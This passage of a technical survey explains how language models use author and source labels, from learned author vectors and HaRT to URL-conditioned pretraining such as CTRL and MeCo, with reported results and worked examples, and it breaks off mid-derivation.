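A learned vector starts as a row of random numbers in a table with one row per author. When the network predicts a text by author $a$, it receives that author's row $v_a$ as well as the words so far. Training adjusts the rows and the network's other parameters $\theta$ together, to lower the total penalty on all signed texts:

$$-\sum_a \sum_{x \in D_a} \sum_i \log_2 p_\theta(x_i \mid x_1, \dots, x_{i-1}, v_a)$$

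Here $D_a$ is the set of texts by $a$. Every text changes $\theta$, but only $a$'s own texts change $v_a$. The network can therefore learn English from all the writers and use each writer's row to represent what distinguishes that writer.

The table of author vectors grows with the number of authors. In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) gave each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector of 1,000 numbers, or 74 million in all. In *Large Human Language Models*, Soni and colleagues object that this growth limits how far the method can scale, though they prefer it to training a separate model for every user, because separate models can't share what they learn. Now that models have billions of parameters, storage is probably a smaller problem than lack of data. Many people have signed only a few short texts, which is very little data for fitting 1,000 numbers.

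A writer who was not in the training data has no row. The developer can hold $\theta$ fixed and fit a new row to some of that person's texts, but each new writer requires another training run, even if a short one. Li and colleagues left the handling of speakers not known in advance to later work. The 2018 survey *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* mentions a 2017 extension that learned to reply as a given person without any of that person's recorded conversations.

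A tag is ordinary text, such as a name or a number at the top of a document. The model can therefore train on tagged text without any change to the network, and what it learns about the author goes into its shared parameters. The tag takes up a few tokens of context. In 2019 the writer Gwern Branwen trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on poetry from Project Gutenberg, an archive of out-of-copyright books. In one version, each line began with the catalogue number of its book, which stood in for the poet. Branwen's evidence was mostly samples, which can't show how much the tag improved prediction. In work that Soni and colleagues review, putting a fixed identifier in front of each user's text improved sentiment classification with a single shared model. Such a model can't infer anything about an author from a new number, but it may be able to from a new name if other people have written about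 that person.

The third option is to give the model other texts by the same person before the text it has to predict. Training then requires only a record of which texts share an author, not the author's name. The method also works for new authors, provided they have written something before. In the sum over authors, the model starts the new text with a posterior based on the earlier texts instead of the prior, though it may still be uncertain who is writing.

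A person's past writing can take a lot of computation to process, because in a standard transformer the time and memory needed to relate every token to every other grow with the square of the text's length. Soni and colleagues also consider it an open question how much of that writing a model needs, and which parts.

### Early results with speakers, journalists and forums

Speech recognizers use a language model to choose between phrases that sound alike. Tam and Vozila (2011), in *Unsupervised latent speaker language modeling*, pooled what each user had said and looked for recurring types of speaker, without labels for the types. They modelled a new user as a weighted blend of these types, so the system had to estimate only the weights for that user. This lowered the word error rate by 1.4% compared with a baseline that already adapted to individual speakers.

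Li and colleagues wanted to make chatbots consistent. When asked where it lived, an LSTM trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation gave Los Angeles, then Madrid, then England. This is what we would expect from the sum over authors, because the question doesn't specify who is answering. They therefore fed the speaker's vector to the network at every word of the reply, which lowered perplexity from 47.2 to 42.2. Users who wrote alike ended up with similar vectors, so the model could guess facts about a user that it had never seen. For example, if one British-sounding user had said they lived in the UK, the model became more likely to give that answer for another.

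Human judges compared the two models on pairs of related questions, such as which city and which country the speaker lived in. They judged the model with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases, excluding ties. The improvement was modest, and one simulated user still had a degree in business or in psychology depending on the question's wording. Li and colleagues point out that the ordinary model was a strong baseline, because bland consensus answers tend to agree with one another. They also tested scripts from two television comedies, where a speaker vector lowered perplexity from 27.3 to 25.4. Adding a vector for the person spoken to lowered it only slightly further, to 25.0.

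A fixed vector ignores the fact that people change. Delasalles, Lamprier and Denoyer (2019), in *Learning Dynamic Author Representations with Temporal Language Models*, gave each author a fixed vector $h_a$ and a second vector $h_{a,t}$ that moves from year to year:

$$h_{a,t} = h_{a,t-1} + f(h_{a,t-1}, h_a)$$

The function $f$ is a small network that all authors share. It also takes $h_a$ as input, so two authors at the same point can move in different directions. On *New York Times* headlines by 500 journalists, perplexity was 112.4 without author information, 100.1 with fixed author vectors and 97.1 with vectors that changed over time. On years missing from an author's training data, a model that gave every author an unrelated vector for each year did worse than a model with no author information, with a perplexity of 135.8 compared with 108.8.

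The advantage mostly disappeared when Delasalles and colleagues trained on each journalist's earlier headlines and tested on later ones. Fixed vectors reduced perplexity only from 114.5 to 113.1, and vectors that changed over time reduced it to 110.8. The vectors may have reflected what the journalists covered more than how they wrote. Several journalists whose vectors changed most had switched desks; one went from New York news to the arts and then to world news.

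The same method works for groups. Noble (2020), in *Conditional language models for linguistic variation and change*, described preliminary models with a vector for each of 46 English-language Reddit forums. Noble and Bernardy (2022), in *Conditional Language Models for Community-Level Linguistic Variation*, extended this to 510 forums, each with a vector of 16 numbers. In an LSTM, the vectors lowered perplexity from 68.7 to 66.0. In a transformer, adding the vector before the first layer lowered perplexity from 79.1 to 75.7, but adding it after the second of three layers raised perplexity to 83.5.

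The improvement varied widely between forums. On a forum where players use highly standardized messages to arrange meetings in a video game, the vector cut the LSTM's perplexity from 26.6 to 9.8. On a forum about dogs, perplexity fell only from 67.3 to 66.0. Forum names can help in post-training too. *ComPO* (2024) reports that a model tuned on Reddit users' preferences did substantially better when it received the forum's name, and much worse when it received a random forum's name instead.

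| Label | Text | Perplexity without label | Perplexity with label | Saving per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker vector (Li and colleagues) | Twitter replies | 47.2 | 42.2 | 0.16 bits |
| Fixed author vector (Delasalles and colleagues) | Headlines | 112.4 | 100.1 | 0.17 bits |
| Moving author vector (Delasalles and colleagues) | Headlines | 112.4 | 97.1 | 0.21 bits |
| Forum vector (Noble and Bernardy) | Reddit comments | 68.7 | 66.0 | 0.06 bits |

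These texts are all short, so the label should matter more here than on whole web pages. A headline in the *New York Times* corpus averages about 12 tokens, so the fixed vector saved roughly 2 bits per headline. Knowing which of 500 journalists wrote it could save at most about 9 bits, if all the journalists were equally likely. The networks were also small, and a stronger one might use the label better, or it might infer more about the author from the words and need the label less.

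### Human Language Modeling

Soni, Matero and colleagues (2022), in *Human Language Modeling*, start from a statistical mistake known as the ecological fallacy. In their use, it means treating several observations from one source as if they were independent. Ordinary training makes this mistake when it shuffles a person's posts among everyone else's. Their alternative is to predict token $i$ of a person's text number $t$ from the tokens before it and from a state $U$ that summarizes the person's earlier texts:

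$$p(w_{t,i} \mid w_{t,1}, \dots, w_{t,i-1},\; U_{1:t-1})$$

If $U$ is the same for everyone, training is ordinary next-token prediction. If $U$ differs between people but never changes for any one person, it is a fixed author vector. In the chosen design, $U$ is a state that changes as the person writes.

Their model, HaRT, is a version of GPT-2 with 12 layers. It puts one person's posts in order of time and cuts them into blocks of 1,024 tokens. While it reads block $i$, the state from the previous block enters at layer 2, where it helps to form the queries. A query determines which earlier tokens a given token draws information from, so the same words can connect differently for different people:

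$$Q_i = W_q^{\top}\,[H_i^{(1)};\, U_{i-1}]$$

$H_i^{(1)}$ is the output of layer 1, and the semicolon means that the two lists of numbers are joined end to end. After the block, the output of layer 11 updates the state:

$$U_i = \tanh\left(W_U U_{i-1} + W_H H_i^{(11)}\right)$$

Here $W_q$, $W_U$ and $W_H$ are learned matrices, and tanh keeps each number between −1 and 1. The initial state $U_0$ is an average computed from more than 500 training users, so a new user's state starts out typical and becomes more specific to them with every block. The number of parameters does not depend on the number of users.

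Soni and colleagues trained HaRT on Facebook posts and tweets by 96,000 people with at least 50 posts each, and tested it on 2,000 others. HaRT's perplexity was 26.1 (27.5 according to an appendix), compared with 48.5 for a GPT-2 trained on the same collection. The gap is about 0.9 bits per token, roughly five times the reduction from the speaker vectors on Twitter. HaRT's advantage was only a little larger for authors included in the training data, with perplexity 51% of GPT-2's, compared with 57% for new authors.

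The comparison is not a fair measure of what the author contributes, because GPT-2 trained on single messages while HaRT had thousands of tokens to read first. Those tokens include running topics, friends' names and favourite phrases, which any model could use if they were in its context. A better control would be an ordinary GPT-2 with as many of the person's posts as fit in its context. Soni and colleagues trained a version of HaRT that read full blocks without passing a state between them, but they compared it only on classifying tweets. The state raised the F1 score from 68.7 to 71.1 for detecting the writer's stance on an issue and from 77.0 to 78.3 for sentiment.

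HaRT also did better than GPT-2 after further training on four tasks: predicting stance, sentiment, and the author's age and openness to new ideas. However, much of the gain on tweets depended little on having the author's earlier posts when making a prediction. On stance, GPT-2 scored 68.6 and HaRT scored 71.1, but HaRT still scored 70.8 when it received no earlier posts. Training on whole histories seems to have made HaRT better at classifying single tweets.

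### Do larger models still gain from an author's earlier texts?

A large model is trained on text by a great many people, so it might infer from one message what GPT-2 needed an author's history to learn. *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context* (Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues, March 2026) tested this with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, around 65 times as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Soni and colleagues dropped the separate user state. Because Llama accepts long inputs, they joined each author's documents in chronological order, with a marker between them.

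They used Llama as released and a second version, HU-Llama, which they trained further to predict the next token in the joined histories of 117,656 authors, with up to 8,192 tokens per author. The 889 million tokens came from blogs, books, Twitter, Reddit, Amazon reviews and the question site Stack Exchange. To save computing power, they compressed the original network, kept it fixed, and trained only small additions to it, which made up about 0.17% of the parameters.

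They then trained both versions further on eight tasks. Six concern a single text, such as predicting a review's star rating, and the other two concern the writer. The table shows F1 scores out of 100, except for age, where it shows the correlation between predicted and true age.

| Task | Llama, one text at a time | Llama, with the author's history | HU-Llama, with the author's history |
|---|---|---|---|
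| Film reviews | 66.4 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Business reviews | 70.9 | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| Book reviews | 65.3 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Electronics reviews | 65.3 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| Stance of a tweet | 71.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| Sentiment of a tweet | 76.4 | 76.1 | 75.3 |
| Occupation | 52.5 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
| Age | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

History clearly helps with reviews and with age. It doesn't help with tweets, but most authors in those two datasets had no earlier tweets. Soni and colleagues count occupation among the six of eight tasks that gained, though history didn't improve plain Llama's occupation score in the run shown in the table. In two repeat runs with different random starting points, history raised that score by about 5 points, and HU-Llama's extra training added at most another point. Its 5-point lead over plain Llama in the table may therefore be partly luck.

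The extra training mattered more when Soni and colleagues froze the network and trained only a simple classifier on its internal state. Plain Llama then did worse with history than without it on all six single-text tasks, while HU-Llama with history beat plain Llama without it on all eight tasks. Some of that improvement came from the new training text rather than its arrangement by author. A control model trained on the same corpus with every document separate, and then tested on one document at a time, beat HU-Llama on stance and sentiment and came within 1.2 points of it on all four kinds of review. The control was further behind on occupation, scoring 50.6 to HU-Llama's 54.7.

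Putting an author's earlier texts in the prompt did not work as well as training. With the chat version of the same model, doing so improved results on three of the six single-text tasks and worsened them on the other three. Individual errors suggest that what the model infers from old texts can outweigh clear evidence in the current one. One reviewer with a long record of angry reviews praised a Chinese restaurant and gave it four stars, but the model predicted one.

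So an author's other writing can still improve the performance of an 8-billion-parameter model, at least when the model is trained on the task with that writing in its input. But none of the eight tasks measures how well the model predicts the author's next words, which is where HaRT improved sharply. Llama 3.1 8B is also small by the standards of 2026, and no one has yet repeated the experiment on a much larger model.

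### Inferring authors nobody has labelled

All these methods require a record of which texts share an author. Most web pages have no such record, and in February 2025 Demski proposed inferring this information during pretraining. The proposal is modeled on the paragraph vector, which Quoc Le and Tomas Mikolov introduced in *Distributed Representations of Sentences and Documents* (2014). They gave every paragraph its own vector and trained it to help predict the paragraph's words. For a new paragraph, they held the rest of the network fixed and fitted only the new vector. The vectors come to encode whatever information improves the predictions, without anyone specifying what they should represent.

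Demski's version adds names:

1. Each document gets an author vector, which training adjusts in the same way as a paragraph vector.
2. If the author is known, a strong constraint makes all documents by that author share one vector.
3. A separate network translates between vectors and names. It trains on names beforehand, so that it won't attribute unsigned pages to nonsense strings.
4. If the author is unknown, the system estimates a name together with the vector. When two documents receive the same name but different vectors, a penalty pulls the vectors together.
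5. Dates and other properties get vectors by the same method.

People who share a name would need longer identifiers. The finished model should still predict unlabeled text, by inferring the vectors as it processes the text. Users could also set the vectors to mix several authors or to request an unusually knowledgeable one.

Demski didn't specify an architecture, but estimating the labels and the model together follows the pattern of the EM algorithm. In each round, the system first uses Bayes' rule to compute $q(a)$, the posterior probability of each author $a$, for every unsigned text. It then refits the model as if each unsigned text were a fraction $q(a)$ of a text by $a$. For example, suppose that authors A and B have each signed 10 short texts that use "colour" or "color" once. A wrote "colour" in 9 texts and B in 1. Another 100 texts are unsigned, 30 with "colour" and 70 with "color".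 If the system starts by treating A and B as equally likely, it credits A with 90% of each unsigned "colour" text and 10% of each unsigned "color" text, or 27 + 7 = 34 texts in total.

After refitting, A's rate of "colour" is (9 + 27)/(10 + 34), or 82%, and B's rate is (1 + 3)/(10 + 66), or 5%. A's share of the unsigned texts is 34%. These values predict "colour" in 31% of unsigned texts, close to the actual 30%, whereas the starting values predicted 50%. Each further round fits the data at least as well as the one before.

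A model can fit the texts well and still attribute them to the wrong authors. A third person who had signed nothing could have written all 100 unsigned texts, and the calculation would give the same result. Most unsigned text on the web is by people who have signed nothing, so the system would have to create vectors for authors it can't name. It also can't compute $q$ over millions of authors for every page, so it would need a network to approximate $q$.

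### When the model ignores the hidden variable

Systems that learn such a guess usually train on a lower bound for the log probability of the text. If $z$ is the hidden variable and $q(z \mid x)$ the guess after reading the whole text, the bound is

$$\log_2 p(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log_2 p(x \mid z)\right] - \mathrm{KL}\left(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\right)$$

The first term on the right measures how well the model predicts the text given $z$. The KL term is a penalty, in bits, for how far the guess departs from the prior. Without this penalty, $z$ could contain the text itself.

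A strong predictor can avoid the penalty by ignoring $z$, leaving the guess equal to the prior, and inferring the author from the context, as the ideal unlabelled model does. In the original spelling example, identifying the author takes 0.72 bits per document on average, and knowing the author saves at most the same amount. The hidden variable therefore gives no net benefit to a network that already infers the author well.

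In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space* (2015), Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues found that their LSTM tended to ignore its hidden vector unless they phased in the KL penalty gradually and deleted some of the words from its context. Deleting words weakens the predictor, which is undesirable in a model meant to predict text. Demski's known authors may offer a better remedy. A signed text supplies its author without any KL penalty, so using the vector there can improve the network's predictions, but this gives the network no incentive to infer a vector for an unsigned text.

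A penalty that is too low can cause the opposite error, where a vector fitted to one document encodes the document's contents instead of its author. Sharing one vector across all of an author's documents prevents this, but only for authors with many documents.

François Fleuret tested learned hidden variables on a larger scale in *The Free Transformer* (2025). He gives the example of film reviews, which an ordinary transformer writes without first fixing whether they will be favourable. Fleuret's model receives one of 65,536 hidden values for each token, halfway through its layers. During training, an encoder uses the whole text to select these values. During generation, the program draws them at random. To keep the network from ignoring the values, Fleuret penalizes the information they carry only above a fixed number of bits per token.

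He showed the effect of this allowance on artificial strings that contained some noise and a block of one repeated letter at a random position. With a tiny allowance, the network behaved like an ordinary transformer. As the allowance grew, the hidden values encoded the block's position, and then the noise as well. With the largest allowance, they encoded the whole string, and the network generated faulty strings. On real text, models with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters did better than ordinary transformers on several tests, including some in programming and mathematics, while using about 3% more computation.

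Fleuret's hidden values can change at every token, and nothing links them to a person or makes two documents by the same writer share them, so they do not represent authors. One doubt about Demski's plan was whether large networks can use variables nobody labelled, and Fleuret's results make it more plausible that they can. Nobody appears to have carried out that plan at scale, inferring vectors for unsigned pages and linking vectors to real names where those are known. It is therefore unclear whether the inferred vectors would correspond to people or to topics and websites, which are easier to recognize and account for more of the word choice.

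## Source labels in pretraining

Few web pages have a usable byline, so Demski's plan would require inferring most authors. Nearly all pages have a URL, because a crawler needs one to fetch them, and *CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) reports that the URL often contains information about the text. Developers who wanted labels for whole web corpora have therefore mostly labeled text by its source.

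A source also tends to have more text than a person, since most people have signed only a few texts. Gao and colleagues counted the web domains in DCLM, a filtered web corpus. The most frequent 0.2% of domains supply about 42% of the documents, with roughly a thousand or more from each. English Wikipedia accounts for 0.26% of documents, just ahead of the programming site Stack Overflow and the *Guardian*. A network can learn a lot about what the labels for these frequent domains mean, but about 35% of the documents come from domains with fewer than about 100 documents each.

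### Control codes

CTRL, which Keskar and colleagues built at Salesforce, was the first large model pretrained with source labels. It had 1.63 billion parameters and trained on 140 GB of text, including Wikipedia in four languages, books from Project Gutenberg, Amazon reviews, news and posts from 45 Reddit forums. Keskar and colleagues cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put a control code for the source at the start of each one, so a passage from the middle of a book had the same code as the book's opening. The loss is the usual next-token loss with the code added to the context, so the code affects the prediction of even the first token.

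*Plug and Play Language Models* (2019) counts about 50 codes. Their names can be misleading. *BOLD* (2021), a study of bias in generated text, traces the code "Opinion" to a single Reddit forum where people invite others to try to change their views, and "Thought" to another for idle observations. A user who sets "Opinion" is therefore asking for text like that forum's rather than a newspaper's opinion page.

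In one large part of the corpus, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to, each document began with its full web address. The model learned how the parts of an address relate to the text. Keskar and colleagues invented three CNN addresses that differed only in the year and ended in words about a US president meeting a British prime minister. For 2007 the model wrote about Bush and Blair, for 2014 about Obama and Cameron, and for 2018 about Trump and May. It could also combine codes it had never seen together. Given a diet forum's code followed by a translation template, it wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing ten kilograms.

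Because each sequence has exactly one source code, CTRL can also run the inference backwards. For a given text $x$, the program computes its probability under every code $s$ and applies Bayes' rule:

$$p(s \mid x) \propto p(x \mid s)\; p(s)$$

The model ranks "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" as most typical of a legal advice forum, followed by forums on personal finance and frugality. It ranks the opening of Shakespeare's first sonnet as most typical of Project Gutenberg.

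Keskar and colleagues set the prior $p(s)$ equal for all sources, because using each source's true share of the corpus gave too much weight to the largest ones. Suppose the sentence about the landlord is 20 times as likely under the legal forum's code as under the code for general web pages, but the corpus has 100 times as much text from general web pages. The odds are 20 to 1 for the legal forum with equal priors, but 5 to 1 for the general pages with the true shares. An equal prior therefore favors the source whose writing the sentence most resembles, which may not be the source it most probably came from.

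Small changes in the text can also change the rankings. "Global warming is a lie" best matches a forum for unpopular opinions when it ends with a full stop, but a forum for simple explanations when it doesn't, perhaps because the sentence might continue. Keskar and colleagues warn that the method does not assess whether a statement is true.

The CTRL paper illustrates its model with samples but doesn't compare it with a similar model trained without source labels. The samples show that the labels can control what a model writes, but not whether they help it learn.

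### Marking the useful text

*Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) gives a reason to expect that they would. The researchers measured how much knowledge a model can store by training it on biographies of invented people. The facts were random, so the researchers knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. A birth date, for instance, was one of 67,200 possibilities, or about 16 bits, and an employer was one of 263, or about 8 bits.

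Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter when training presented each fact 1,000 times in various wordings, and about 1 bit when it presented each fact 100 times. When they added seven tokens of junk text for every useful token and kept 100 presentations of each useful fact, the capacity for useful knowledge fell by a factor of 20, to about 0.05 bits per parameter.

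Putting one special token in front of every useful text reduced the loss in storage capacity from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2, so the same model would store about 50 million bits. Longer training helped less. Without the token, a model trained on each fact 300 times stored only a third as much as a model trained on each fact 100 times without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the network can learn from training alone that the token marks text worth remembering. They compare the token to the domain name at the start of a Wikipedia article.

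That comparison is an extrapolation. Gao and colleagues point out that the experiment used two artificial kinds of text and no real web addresses. The token separated useful text from junk perfectly, but a real site usually contains both.

### Training with web domains

Gao and colleagues tested the idea on real web pages with a method called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown". For the first 90% of training, each document starts with a line containing "URL:" and the page's domain, followed by a blank line and then the text. The label is in the context, but the loss covers only the tokens of the document. In preliminary experiments, the model's later test scores were slightly lower when it was also trained to predict the label. The last 10% of training uses ordinary text without labels, so that the model also works without them.

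The main experiment used models with 1.6 billion parameters and 160 billion tokens from DCLM. Over ten tests of knowledge and common sense, the model trained with domain labels averaged 56.7%, compared with 55.7% for an ordinary model. The test prompts included no labels for either model. An ordinary model trained on 240 billion tokens also scored 56.7%, so the model trained with labels matched it using a third less data. Another ordinary model, trained on a more strictly selected 70% of a larger pool, scored 56.0%.

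The gain was uneven across the ten tests. The score on a test of elementary science facts rose by 5.2 points, which accounts for just over half of the average gain. The score on a test of truthfulness rose by 3.3 points, while scores on three tests of everyday reasoning fell by between 0.9 and 1.6 points. The labelled model's lead also came late, growing from 0.3 points after 80 billion tokens to 1.5 points after 144 billion.

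Labels did not improve perplexity, which was 13.3 with them and 13.2 without, although more data did lower it to 12.9. On a long page, a domain label, like an author label, can reduce the loss per token only slightly. If labels improve test scores by a whole point, they probably do so by changing what the network learns during training rather than by adding information to each prediction.

Gao and colleagues ran each setting only once because of the cost. To estimate the effect of chance, they took the ordinary model at 90% of its training and finished it three times on different data. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6, which suggests that a difference of one point is real. But the three runs had nine tenths of their training in common, and runs with different starting points might vary more. The better evidence is that labels helped in every comparison:

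| Corpus | Parameters | Training tokens | Without labels | With domain labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM | 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 |
| DCLM | 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 |
| DCLM | 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 |
| DCLM | 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 |
| RefinedWeb | 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 53.2 | 54.0 |
| C4 | 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 50.5 | 51.6 |

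If labels made no difference, all six comparisons would favour them only about once in 64 tries. The size of the benefit is less certain and depends on training details unrelated to sources. Training programs usually pack several documents into one long sequence, and Gao and colleagues normally prevented the model from using one document to predict another in the same sequence. When they allowed it, the ordinary model's score fell to 55.0 and the labelled model's only to 56.6, which widened the gap to 1.6 points. They suggest the address helps the model handle unrelated text in its context.

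### An attempt at replication

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models of similar size (1.5 billion parameters) on 100 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu. They used full web addresses as labels instead of domains, and had no separate final stage without labels. They labeled a random 90% of the training text and left the label space empty for the rest.

With addresses as labels, the model averaged 47.8% on nine tests, compared with 46.7% for an ordinary model. It reached the ordinary model's final score after 60 billion tokens, 40% fewer than the ordinary model needed. These results come from tests that put five solved examples before each question. Without the examples, however, the labelled model scored 46.9% and the ordinary one 46.7%. The tests supplied no address, and a question alone gives much less evidence about what kind of text it belongs to than a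 question with five examples.

Other labels didn't help. Labeling text with a quality score gave 46.6%, and labeling it with its topic and format gave 46.7%. Adding either label to the address removed the address's benefit, and adding both lowered the result to 46.0%.

Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi also followed the MeCo recipe and found no gain. Their model scored 46.7% with examples and 46.2% without them. They mention differences in data, models and test software as possible reasons. Another might be the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Their peak rate was a tenth of the one Gao and colleagues used for models of this size. FineWeb-Edu is also a narrower corpus, and a domain name may provide less information about a page when the least educational pages have been removed.

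The replication therefore confirms that web addresses can speed up training, while leaving it doubtful that MeCo's exact recipe works outside the original setup.

### Which labels help

Both groups compared several kinds of label. The table's second column comes from Gao and colleagues, and the third comes from the follow-up study *Beyond URLs*, in which Fan and colleagues used the same model size and corpus as in the earlier EPFL paper. The two columns report different tests, so scores are comparable only within a column.

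| Label before the text | Gao and colleagues, ten tests | Fan and colleagues, nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.7 | 46.7 |
| Full address | 56.8 | 47.7 |
| Domain | 56.7 | 47.2 |
| Scrambled domain | 56.7 | – |
| Ending of the domain, such as "org" | 56.2 | – |
| Part of the address after the domain | – | 46.9 |
| Topic in a model's own words | 56.6 | 47.3 (with format) |
| Topic and format from fixed lists | – | 46.7 |
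| Quality in 3 grades | – | 46.6 |
| Quality in about 26 grades | – | 47.3 |

Gao and colleagues replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every page from that site. This removed informative words in the names, such as "physics" or "news", but still identified which pages belonged together. The model scored exactly as well as it did with real names. Labels therefore seem to help learning by grouping similar documents, whatever the labels are. Topics assigned by another language model group pages differently and worked nearly as well, but producing them took about 1,500 hours of GPU time, roughly as much as training the model. Real names are still more useful to people, who can't guess which random string stands for an encyclopedia.

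The groups need to be fairly small. The ending "org" covers sites as different as charities and Wikipedia, and using only the ending lost about half of the gain. Gao and colleagues also tried naming only the most frequent domains and marking the others "unknown". Even when the named domains covered 65% of the documents, the model did worse than the one given every domain. Groups of fewer than about 100 pages seem to contribute something, though the differences between these runs are only a few tenths of a point.

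*Beyond URLs* also concludes that labels speed up training only if they make fine distinctions. The earlier study had rounded its quality scores to whole numbers, which left only the grades 3, 4 and 5. When Fan and colleagues kept one decimal place, the model's score rose from 46.6 to 47.3, and it matched the ordinary model after 60 billion tokens. Letting a language model describe the topic and format freely, instead of choosing from fixed lists, raised the score from 46.7 to 47.3.

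The number of distinctions a label makes can't fully explain whether it helps. The 576 fixed pairs of topic and format did not help, even though they can carry up to 9.2 bits of information about a document, compared with at most 4.7 bits for the roughly 26 quality grades that did. Perhaps a fine-grained quality score gives the network information it would otherwise be slow to learn, while a broad topic is obvious from the first sentence or two.

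The two groups disagree about how much of the web address to use. Gao and colleagues found that the domain alone did as well as the full address. Fan and colleagues found that the full address was half a point better than the domain alone, although the rest of the address had little effect by itself. They think the two parts complement each other.

A full URL also makes the training loss look better than it should. In the EPFL experiments, it was the only label that clearly made the loss fall faster. Fan and colleagues attribute this to copying, since the model can take words such as the name of a dish straight from the URL. Copying those words lowers the loss even if the model has learned nothing more about recipes.

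The comparisons in *Beyond URLs* are somewhat more reliable than those in the other two studies, because Fan and colleagues averaged three runs of every setting that beat the ordinary model. However, the ordinary model's result appears to come from a single run, and its scores are identical to those in the earlier paper on every test, as are the scores for the coarse labels. The two EPFL papers therefore share part of their evidence, including the baseline. If that baseline scored low by chance, every label would look better in both papers.

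### Why grouping might help

Gao and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that the network learns which sources or topics are useful and prioritizes them, as Allen-Zhu and Li suggested. This would have the same effect as a developer including more of the best sources in the corpus. The other is that the labels help the network organize its internal representation of the corpus, whether or not some groups are better than others.

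Fan and colleagues found some support for the second idea. They ran documents through their trained models and used small classifiers to predict each document's topic, quality or author from the model's internal state after at most 100 tokens. The ordinary model gave the lowest accuracy on all three tasks. For authors, the task was to tell apart 13 writers of *Guardian* articles, and the models trained with full addresses or free topic descriptions did best. Training with source labels therefore seems to make individual writers easier to recognize, even though no label named a writer. Some of the improvement may come from recognizing each writer's topics.

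These results don't rule out the first hypothesis. A network that gave priority to good sources would also need to represent quality, and the models trained with addresses or fine quality scores represented it best. The results with scrambled domains fit both hypotheses, because a network could learn which random strings go with useful pages.

A further experiment by Fan and colleagues suggests that part of the gain doesn't require an informative label. They put the same five new tokens in front of nearly every document. The tokens had no prior meaning and could not distinguish one document from another, yet the model averaged 47.1%, compared with 46.7% for the ordinary one. The model used one of the five tokens much less in high-quality documents than in others. It had apparently used the tokens to track quality, which it must have inferred from the text. This resembles the use of hidden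 variables in Fleuret's model, but without a separate encoder to choose their values.

### Labels after the text

A label can also go at the end of a document, where it can't help the model predict the text before it. Instead, the model has to predict the label from the text, and Fan and colleagues included the label's tokens in the loss for this purpose. This trains $p(s \mid x)$, the probability of the source $s$ given the text $x$, rather than the $p(x \mid s)$ that a label at the start trains.

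Free descriptions of topic and format worked best in this position, averaging 47.3%, the same as when they came first. Quality labels with three grades, which had been useless at the start, averaged 47.1%. Full addresses averaged only 46.8%, perhaps because much of an address is arbitrary and can't be predicted from the page. The best of these models took 80 billion tokens to match the ordinary model's final score, compared with 60 billion for the best labels at the start.

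The model trained with finer quality scores at the end did worse than the one with three grades, scoring 46.8%, although it predicted the quality scores very accurately. Fan and colleagues suspect that the model learned to predict the score at the expense of other skills. Their classifier results fit this explanation, since the classifiers recovered quality slightly better from this model and topic less well. But the difference in test scores comes entirely from one test of social reasoning, where the model with finer scores got 36.5% and the model with three grades got 40.6%. Over the other eight tests, the model with finer scores did very slightly better.

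### Labels in a large released model

The largest models in these experiments had 8 billion parameters, and none trained on more than 240 billion tokens. *Step 3.5 Flash*, published in February 2026 by the Chinese company StepFun, describes a model trained with source labels that has 196 billion parameters, of which 11 billion are active for each token. The model trained on 17.2 trillion tokens, more than 100 times as many as the main MeCo model.

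For roughly the first 3.8 trillion tokens, StepFun included the readable label at the start of each text in the loss. The penalty for a document $x$ with label $s$ then has two parts:

$$-\log_2 p(s, x) = -\log_2 p(s) - \log_2 p(x \mid s)$$

The model learns how common each label is from the first part of the penalty. CTRL's method for ranking sources needs these frequencies as its prior, and Keskar and colleagues had to supply them by hand. After this phase, StepFun kept the labels in the context but dropped the first part of the penalty, assuming the model had already learned to use the labels. From then on, StepFun trained the model only to predict the text.

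This differs from the advice of Gao and colleagues, who excluded the label from the loss throughout training because including it had slightly lowered their scores. The two findings may not conflict, because StepFun's model trained for more than 13 trillion tokens after the change, which is ample to recover from any similar early drop.

StepFun cites earlier research as its reason for using labels, and its description of them includes no comparison with a model trained without them. The report therefore shows that the method is practical at this scale and that one developer thought it worth using, but not how much it helped. It also doesn't show whether the one-point gains in small models persist when a model has 100 times more text to learn to recognize sources from on its own.

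## What labels cost a model that must work without them

A model learns to recognize sources in unlabelled text because doing so improves its predictions. If the training text already names the source, the model gains less by inferring it. But most prompts have no label, so a model trained with labels could be worse at continuing them.

### Using a label and inferring it

With a label $s$ in place of the author, the sum over authors becomes

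$$p(x \mid c) = \sum_s p(x \mid c, s)\; p(s \mid c)$$

Labelled text trains $p(x \mid c, s)$, the prediction for a known source. It does not train $p(s \mid c)$, the guess about the source, because the label is already in the context. Unlabelled text trains both factors, but only through their product summed over all sources.

In the spelling example, author A wrote a fifth of the texts and prefers "colour", while author B prefers "color". Suppose a model trains only on labelled texts and learns both habits perfectly, and a user then gives it no label. Its training doesn't determine what probability it will then give each author. If it treats A and B as equally likely throughout, it gives "colour" a probability of 50% every time. Its average loss at the first spelling is then 0.22 bits higher than the ideal unlabelled model's. The gap grows to 0.57 bits at the second spelling, because only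 the ideal model has used the first as evidence about the author.

Developers can avoid this by leaving some texts unlabelled. If a share $\lambda$ of the texts has labels, the expected loss is

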